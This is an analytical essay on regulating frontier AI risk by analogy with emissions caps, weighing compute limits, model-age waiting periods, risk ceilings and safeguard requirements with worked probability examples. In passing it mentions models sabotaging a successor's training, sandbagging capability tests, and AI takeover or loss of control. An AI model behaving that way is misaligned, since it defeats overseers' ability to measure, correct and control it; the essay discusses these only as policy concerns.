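A government could limit which models do AI research instead of limiting compute. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project estimates that, compared with minimum shares of compute, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once models are very capable, when the danger is greater. The rule would have little effect if AI doesn't speed up research much, so people who doubt that danger have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research, and one reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could say exactly when a model's training ends.

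In November, Amodei proposed something similar as part of a plan for federal law. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. They would have to accept tests and give evaluators employee-like access. The government could block both releases and internal training. The plan also includes a speed limit and capability thresholds.

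The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

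A law that bound every American developer would impose the same wait on all of them, but forecasters expect the resulting delay to be short, as with Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two whose benefits he described in September.

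Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by improving its model in small steps. The rule also limits only one input to research. A company could respond with more chips, more staff or better use of the older model, much as a power station under a limit on one fuel can burn another.

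Amodei's capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of a model if its safety and security had not improved to match its capabilities. Like the commitment Anthropic dropped, they are designed to allow more capable models as safeguards improve. A regulator could avoid this by setting a single capability limit that applied regardless of safeguards. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with private tests that are harder to game. A company might train its models to underperform on such tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by using AI to review the company's research.

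### One per cent per company per month

The AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk ideal if the government can implement it well. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk of a company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a threshold, for example a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company could comply by slowing down, switching to safer but less efficient algorithms or monitoring its models more closely. It could also go faster if it had strong evidence that its next step was safe. Like a limit on risk in Trammell's model, the threshold would let a company use safety gains to increase capability. The project sees this as an advantage because society would have more time to put capable AI to good use.

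The 1 per cent comes from a worked example. The project assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75 per cent, and supposes that the limit on risk could reduce this to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It then spreads the 40 per cent over three companies and 18 months. The project gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan borrowed this example for his model.

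If the risks are independent and every company is exactly at the ceiling, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

total risk = 1 − 0.99^(companies × months)

| Companies | Months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 6 | 18 | 66% |
| 3 | 36 | 66% |
| 6 | 36 | 89% |

A monthly ceiling on each company is therefore a rate limit. Every company in the table obeys it, but the total more than doubles when six companies take three years instead of three companies taking 18 months. Total emissions also rise when a government limits each factory's emissions and new factories open.

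The 42 per cent total assumes that the three companies' risks are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed method and would fail in the same months, the total over 18 months would be 17 per cent. The project would also let the ceiling vary, because it expects less risk early in the period and more towards the end.

To turn the rule into a cap, the government would have to set one risk budget for all companies and the whole period. With a total of 40 per cent, three companies over 18 months could average about 0.94 per cent a month each, and six companies about 0.47 per cent. A new company would have to obtain part of the existing budget, as a new steelworks has to obtain permits under a carbon cap. A company that took twice as long could run only about half the monthly risk. Once the companies had used up the budget, they would all have to stop, and would have the same reason as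 Europe's industries to ask for a looser limit.

A risk budget of 40 per cent is also far more than regulators accept elsewhere. According to the project, the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight-hours. One per cent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be much worse. To keep the total risk from three companies over 18 months at 1 per cent, the government would have to limit each company to about 1 in 5,400 per month.

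All of this assumes that assessors can estimate such probabilities. Westover thinks that they cannot yet do so, and that no convincing evidence of safety exists for any model capable enough to be dangerous. He criticises a related plan, in which a company must persuade auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He expects commercial pressure to lead to approvals based on weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before. He also warns that checking safety just before deployment may be too late, and that thieves can steal a dangerous method before the company deploys anything.

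For now Westover prefers cruder rules, such as a six-month wait before companies use new models for AI research, combined with work on better risk assessment. Lifland also prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's thresholds. The August plan raises some of the same concerns, warning that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe and that a poorly run regime could displace rules that are harder to game.

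### Limits that depend on rivals

A company can also set its limits by looking at its competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by rivals' models. A company using this approach could weaken its protections if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that strict protections achieve little when a less safe model is already available. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

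When a company lowers its protections to match a less safe rival, some kinds of misuse increase little, because criminals could already get the same dangerous instructions from the rival's model. But many harms grow with the number of people who use the less safe model. Suppose a company has 90 million users and causes one serious accident per million, while its rival has 10 million users and causes two per million. Together they cause 110 accidents. If the company lowers its protections to the rival's level, the total rises to 200, even though its model is no less safe than the rival's.

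The company may also misjudge its rival because, as Williams and colleagues point out, companies find it hard to assess their own models and keep some protections secret. If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its protections, it may weaken its own protections unnecessarily. A rival that then compares itself with the weakened model can do the same. If each step raised the risk by 10%, ten steps would multiply it by about 2.6, even though every company had accepted only small increases. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax safety rules because more people had died on a competitor's flights.

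Speed limits can contain a similar exception. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless the limit would make it fall behind a less cautious competitor. In a close race with such a competitor, the exception would apply most of the time.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), proposed that the company with the top-ranked model not use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that "by definition" the frontier would then stand still. But the second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one and take first place, and the former leader could then do the same with the new model. The rule would keep any one company from pulling far ahead, which Howard also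 wanted, but it would not limit capability or how fast it rises. He added that he did not himself want to slow AI self-improvement.

### Objections from law, foreign rivals and abuse of power

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no statute mentions compute shares or limits on capability. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use a law on economic emergencies to impose tariffs, and the Defense Production Act is meant to increase production, not limit it. The commenter estimated that a new law, the rules under it and the lawsuits against them would take four to six years, longer than the project expects AI to take to automate coding.

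Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. The government also took only two days in June to restrict Fable 5. That case shows that officials can stop a release quickly, but a rule on how companies divide their compute would require far more detail and staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even under existing law. That would help them judge a single company but would not create a cap. The best reply may be from a reader who largely accepted the objection and wanted supporters to draft a bill now, so that Congress has one ready after the next serious incident.

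Auditors also need a legal right of access. According to another reader, outside evaluators have employee-level access to a company only because the company allows it, and the company can withdraw that access when an audit threatens to delay training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry.

If American companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on, part of the reduction in risk may be lost abroad, a problem known as leakage. The AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress depends on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American companies discovered. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The US government could lift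 the limits if China came close. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so racing ahead could give China better models to steal.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei similarly argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chip exports. By these estimates, a domestic limit can gain about a year. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and probably require an agreement with China. Such an agreement could last much longer than a domestic limit, but the AI Futures Project warns that unused computing capacity would build up under it, and that companies could turn all of it to capability research at once if the agreement collapsed.

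A government could also abuse its powers. Several readers of the project's plan did not want to give any government, or this one in particular, control over the most powerful technology in the world. Christoph worries that the system for monitoring compute could be used to watch private companies, and one of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they not create an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

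How easily officials could abuse a cap depends on what it limits. A limit on compute applies equally to every company, and auditors can show whether a company has broken it. A limit on risk depends on assessors' judgement, so officials could punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. Regulators can therefore enforce a compute limit more fairly, although compute is a less direct measure of harm.

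Amodei would let the government block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports giving the government this power, because otherwise companies would weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

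## Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

An emissions cap works because officials can count tons, because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, and because a country that emits too much one year can emit less the next. The chance of an AI catastrophe has none of these features. Some of the differences strengthen the case for an absolute risk ceiling, and others strengthen the case for safeguard requirements. One is a reason to doubt that slowing down always helps.

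### Measuring a probability

A meter in a power station's chimney measures emissions directly, and its reading doesn't depend on who owns the station. The nearest equivalent for catastrophe is a company's record of avoiding one, which is weak evidence of the risk it runs. A company that runs a risk of 1 per cent a month has an 83 per cent chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe. At 5 per cent a month, it has a 40 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent confident from a clean record alone that the risk was below 1 per cent a month, a regulator would need a record of almost 25 years, and the systems would have changed many times by then.

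Regulators therefore have to rely on judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the case for and against risk thresholds, which it defines as limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. An absolute risk ceiling is one example.

A risk threshold addresses the harm itself, while a limit on compute or capability may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It can express different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company divide its safety budget sensibly. Setting the threshold in advance also stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding it is acceptable. And the threshold leaves the method open, so companies aren't tied to protections that may soon be out of date.

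The main argument against capping AI risk the way emissions are capped is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody can list every way a general-purpose system might cause harm. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that other industries' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from a one-in-a-million to a one-in-100-billion chance per year.

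A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors judge each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but a bias they share would compound. If the final estimate is the product of five figures, one for each stage, and each is a third too low, the result is 13 per cent of what it should be.

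Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more protection, and would rely on the capability thresholds day to day.

Two years later, the AI Futures Project was more favourable to limits on risk. It argued that a fixed limit on research compute causes most of its delay early, while a limit on risk can slow companies late, when the danger is greatest. But it warned that a limit on near-term risk might not reward long-term safety research. Westover objected that nobody can yet make the risk estimates, the same weakness that Koessler and colleagues identified.

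Nuclear regulators do use numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the French limit is stricter. Engineers can estimate this risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no equivalent records exist for AI. British regulators rely less on numbers and require operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

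For now, the measurement problem favours safeguard requirements, as it does for farm runoff. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the similar case of pollution that seeps into the ground from open-pit mines.

### Risks that do not add up like tons

Adding up the risks of several AI companies, unlike adding up tons of emissions, requires knowing how their failures are related. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a flaw that all the companies share is less dangerous than separate flaws, as in the earlier example of the monthly ceiling. But a shared flaw also makes it more likely that all the companies will fail together.

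Suppose three companies each use a filter with a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that all three fail is 5 per cent if they use the same filter and 1 in 8,000 if they use unrelated ones. If a company whose systems still work could help contain the damage, it's better for the filters to differ.

Misuse is also hard to count because terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, whereas a power station causes all of its own emissions. Koessler and colleagues would therefore usually count only the increase in risk that a model causes. Like the value of a forest offset, that increase depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. They point out that it's unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or those of its rivals.

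Different kinds of risk are also hard to trade. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to permits and finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefit of limiting one good does not depend on the level of the other, trading is never the best choice, even at an exchange rate based on expected benefits. Permits for biological misuse risk should therefore probably not be exchangeable for permits for loss-of-control risk. Trading would shift risk to wherever protection was most expensive, and the harm from each further increase in risk there might grow quickly.

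This counts against tradable permits but does not help in choosing between a ceiling and safeguards. Regulators can still combine risks that lead to the same harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rules for rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million.

### No chance to correct a mistake

Governments can measure excess carbon emissions and respond, although the correction is slow and incomplete because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. When the EU issued too many carbon permits, for example, it later held some back. If an AI company exceeds a risk ceiling, nothing may happen and nobody will notice, or there may be a catastrophe that may be impossible to correct. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate the risk of a company's future operations, because a review after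 the event is useless if a single failure is irreversible.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how little time a regulator might have. His scenario again starts from an 18-month race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. He sets a risk ceiling of about 4.9 per cent a month for the whole industry. At full speed, the companies first exceed it after 13 months. Less than five months later, another month at the level of danger they have reached would carry about a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

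A pause that begins after the companies have exceeded the limit cannot undo the breach, but one that begins too early may not help enough. In one version of the model, stronger AI makes safety research more productive, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful by the end. Under these assumptions, and with a looser limit of about 15 per cent a month, a year-long pause keeps the companies within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8.

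Irreversibility strengthens the case for an absolute limit on total risk, because a safeguard requirement lets that total grow with scale and nobody can undo the resulting harm. It is also a reason to set the limit well below the risk that society would accept if risk estimates were exact.

### Safety knowledge that lasts

A scrubber cleans the smoke of one power station, but a safety method that researchers develop for one AI model may also protect the next one. Other companies can use the method too if the researchers publish it.

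Suppose three companies each run a 2 per cent risk, about 6 per cent in total. One publishes a method that halves the risk per unit of scale, then doubles its own scale, so its risk stays at 2 per cent. The other two adopt the method but lack the chips to expand, so their risks fall to 1 per cent each. The total falls to about 4 per cent. The rebound is 100 per cent for the first company but only about 33 per cent for the industry.

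Gan's model includes an extreme example of a lasting gain. A company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half its compute takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to more safety research. The company ends at the same level of capability, but the chance of catastrophe is about 2 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

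Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. In another version, the company spends seven and a half months on safety before it resumes, customers lose 4.1 per cent, and the risk is 8 per cent. All these figures assume that early knowledge keeps its value. A simpler plan has a one-year pause at the start and less compute for safety. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way, that plan's benefit falls from 60 percentage points to 44.

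Because knowledge lasts, safeguard requirements that include safety research have an advantage over a ceiling on risk, especially if companies must publish the research. A ceiling gives a company a reason to reduce its risk this month, but less reason to work on a method that will reduce risk in two years, perhaps at a rival.

### Time spent exposed to danger

An idling car burns fuel without going anywhere, and AI has a similar danger that depends on time. In Gan's hazard equation, this is state hazard, which accrues every month from models in use. He calls the danger of training a stronger model step hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast.

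Suppose companies climb ten steps in capability, and each step adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard while each month adds 0.005. If the climb takes 18 months, the total is 0.19, which gives a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it takes 30 months and the companies learn nothing from the extra time, the total is 0.25, or 22 per cent. If they learn enough in the extra year to halve both the hazard per step and the hazard per month, the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

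Gan's figures follow the same pattern. If safety research produces no knowledge, limiting capability research so that the race takes 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points. The second rule raises it more because most of its delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

A 12-month pause at the start is an exception. It lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. From about month 13, even a pause raises the risk.

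A ceiling can also increase the risk. In ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research, its effect ranged from a 24-point rise in the chance of catastrophe to a 74-point fall. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research lowered the chance in every version, by 15 to 71 points. This is a reason to prefer rules that guarantee safety work over rules that only guarantee delay.

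Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological progress would not be safe either, because humanity already has nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. They give two reasons why faster growth may lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. One is that society spends less time at each level of technology. If the cumulative hazard of a dangerous period is 0.4, the chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent. Passing through it twice as fast, with the same danger per year at each level, halves the hazard and lowers the chance to 18 per cent.

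The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, because an extra euro matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk may therefore rise with wealth and then fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings the safer stage sooner. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner called the dangerous stage a "time of perils". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains his argument as accepting higher risk per year in exchange for fewer years of risk. This is almost the rebound effect in reverse, because growth in scale pays for a lower rate.

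In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. But the argument in the 2024 version is about speeding up all technology, including safety technology, while a race between AI companies mainly speeds up capability. Their result can also fail if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself causes danger, as it does with Gan's step hazard when faster progress makes each step riskier. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall quickly.

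### Dangers that AI could reduce

More capable or more widely available AI might also prevent other disasters, for example by helping to develop vaccines or repair software. Suppose it would cut the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year. A one-year delay would then add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from pandemics. The delay is clearly worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 point, but it makes people less safe overall if it lowers that risk by only 0.05 points. Other dangers hardly change the answer in Gan's scenario, where a pause can lower AI risk by tens of points, but they matter much more to someone who thinks the risk from AI is small.

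Risk thresholds usually measure only harm, and regulators account for benefits by loosening the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Such benefits affect how strict a rule should be, but they are not a reason to prefer a ceiling to safeguards. They do support limiting research on stronger models before limiting the use of existing ones, which can already help with vaccines and software.

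### When a fixed limit beats a price

Weitzman (1974) asks whether a government that is unsure about costs should fix a quantity or a price. Suppose officials estimate that companies should remove 100 tons of pollution, because removing one more ton would then cost 10 euros and bring 10 euros of benefit. They can order companies to remove 100 tons or pay them 10 euros per ton removed.

The next ton actually costs only 8 euros, and each further ton costs 1 euro more than the one before. At a price of 10 euros, companies remove 102 tons. Whether that is better than 100 depends on how quickly the benefit of another ton falls.

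| Fall in benefit per extra ton | Best amount | Loss if officials order 100 tons | Loss if officials pay €10 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.00 | 100.5 tons | €0.50 | €4.50 |
| €0.50 | 101.3 tons | €1.33 | €0.33 |

If the benefit falls steeply, the extra 2 tons are mostly wasted, and the order is better. If it falls slowly, the price is better because companies use their knowledge of the lower cost. In Weitzman's formula, with *b* for the steepness of the benefit curve, *c* for that of the cost curve and σ² for the variance of the officials' error about costs,

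advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

With σ² = 4 and *c* = 1, the advantage of a price is −4 euros when *b* is 3 and +1 euro when *b* is 0.5, matching the differences in the table. A fixed quantity is better whenever *b* is greater than *c*.

Weitzman gives the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming as an example of a steep benefit curve. An AI system that could escape human control above some level of capability would be a more serious case. If the harm jumps at that level, a fixed limit below it is better than a charge that companies can choose to pay.

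Uncertainty about the benefits alone does not enter the formula, because it harms both methods equally. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore isn't enough to justify a cap. The uncertainty does matter if benefits tend to be high when costs are high. If AI systems are hard to make safe, for example, slowing down may cost companies more and also protect people more, which strengthens the case for a cap.

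Weitzman assumes that companies can deliver exactly the quantity officials order. This is true of tons of emissions and amounts of compute, but not of a probability that assessors have to estimate. His result therefore supports a cap on a measurable quantity more directly than it supports a ceiling on risk.

Gan applies the same idea to delay. His ceiling fixes the danger but not the delay, which is 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 if it is half as productive and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that divide compute between uses fix the dates instead, so the danger varies. A government that fears a catastrophe and also fears a foreign rival catching up within a year would like to limit both the danger and the delay.

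Whether a rule can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, research must make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which takes 5.8 halvings of the danger. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the companies need about 17 of the 30 months they have. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no rule can keep both promises. At 69 per cent or more, a year of safety research followed by normal development can keep both. Between those figures, Gan's analysis does not settle the question, and nobody has measured how productive the research actually is.

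### Extreme losses and cautious averages

Weitzman's 2009 argument about catastrophic climate change concerned fat tails, which are probabilities that fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose a loss of 10 has a 1 per cent chance. If every doubling of the loss halves the chance, a loss of 20 has a 0.5 per cent chance and a loss of 40 has a 0.25 per cent chance. Each of these adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If every doubling instead cuts the chance to a tenth, the total approaches 0.125.

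Weitzman argued that limited evidence about extreme warming leaves its probability distribution with a fat tail. Combined with the common assumption that welfare losses grow without limit as people approach having nothing, this makes the expected loss infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions and implies paying almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Another economist, Robert Pindyck, argued that the conclusion changes if the worst possible loss is finite, and that strong climate policy can make sense even without fat tails.

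Their criticism matters for AI because the models by Trammell and Gan treat a catastrophe as a finite loss, with uncertainty about how likely it is. Extreme possibilities can still dominate the average. Suppose nine assessors put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 10 per cent. The average is 1.09 per cent, and more than nine tenths of it comes from one person. The nine may well be right, but a regulator who used the most common estimate would ignore most of the expected harm. A regulator can account for such disagreement by using the average to set a ceiling, whereas a list of required safeguards has no obvious place for it.

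### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Uncertainty can also make people less willing to cooperate. In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put people in groups of ten. Each person could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents and ten at 1 euro, and every chip paid each member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a simulated climate disaster cost each member 15 euros.

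When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, each person could do their share by buying 15 for 6 euros. If the group was on course for exactly 150, anyone who held back one expensive chip would save 1 euro and lose more than 15 euros. It was therefore in each person's interest to cooperate, and groups generally did.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, one more chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each person. The usual payment brought this to 20 cents. The whole group gained 2 euros from an expensive chip, but the buyer paid 1 euro and gained only 20 cents, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation.

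With these payoffs, an individual gains from buying an expensive chip only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. A second experiment, published in 2014, also found a sharp divide between groups with little uncertainty about the threshold, which often cooperated, and groups with large uncertainty, which usually failed.

AI companies do not know at what capability a catastrophe becomes likely, so fear of one may not be enough to make them all hold back. A law can set a known threshold. A company that would ignore a vague danger somewhere between 100 and 200 on a capability scale may stop at 150 if it will lose its licence there. This favours a definite limit that auditors can check. A ceiling that moves with each new risk estimate brings back some of the uncertainty.

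### A ceiling based on a bad estimate

Suppose a company runs 10 units of scale a year, and each unit really carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. By simple multiplication, its total risk is 10 per cent. A regulator then limits that total to 1 per cent. If assessors estimate the risk correctly, the company may run only one unit. If their estimate is ten times too low, they think each unit carries a 0.1 per cent risk, so the company may keep all 10 and the limit gives no protection.

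A safeguard requirement instead makes the company install protections that actually halve the danger per unit. The company responds by growing to 13 units, so its risk is 6.5 per cent. The requirement was expected to cut risk by 5 percentage points but cuts it by only 3.5, a rebound of 30 per cent.

| How far the estimate is too low | Ceiling alone | Safeguards alone | Ceiling and safeguards | Both, plus a cap of 10 units |
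|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 6.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 times | 3% | 6.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 6.5 times | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 10% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5% |

The ceiling is better than the safeguards as long as the estimate is less than 6.5 times too low. If the estimate could be either correct or ten times too low, the ceiling gives a lower average risk unless the chance of the tenfold error is above 61 per cent. A doubtful estimate can therefore be worth using, but a company that controls the estimate can make the tenfold error very likely. The example also assumes that the safeguards work as well as the regulator expects.

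Using both rules is never worse here than using either alone. The safeguards limit the damage when the estimate is wrong, and the ceiling limits the scale when the estimate is roughly right. The cap on units helps when the estimate is badly wrong, because it does not depend on the estimate.

### Rules in combination

Other industries already combine limits with safeguards. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A company that persuades assessors its risk is below the upper limit therefore still has to improve its protections.

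Applied to AI, a combination might have these parts:

| Rule | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Known dangers, such as theft and help with weapons | Growth in scale |
| Minimum compute for published safety research | Later models and other companies | Most present danger |
| Cap on compute for capability research | Growth in scale, even if risk estimates are wrong | Better algorithms |
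| Risk ceiling | Dangers that assessors recognise but the other rules overlook | Dangers that assessors underestimate |

A monthly ceiling on risk should also be combined with a total risk budget. Gan calculates that companies could stay below his monthly ceiling for 30 months and still create as much as a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over that period, although the companies in his simulations create far less risk.

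A regulator could also let risk estimates tighten the other rules but never loosen them. If assessors found a danger, the company would have to stop or add protections. If they found little danger, it would still need the safeguards and face the cap. The company would then gain much less from a low estimate, so it would have less incentive to argue for one. The drawback is that a company whose systems really were safe could not move faster.

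The regulator could raise the cap as the estimates improved. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are common enough to be counted. If assessors predicted ten near misses in a year and the companies reported a hundred, the regulator would know before any catastrophe that the estimates were too low.
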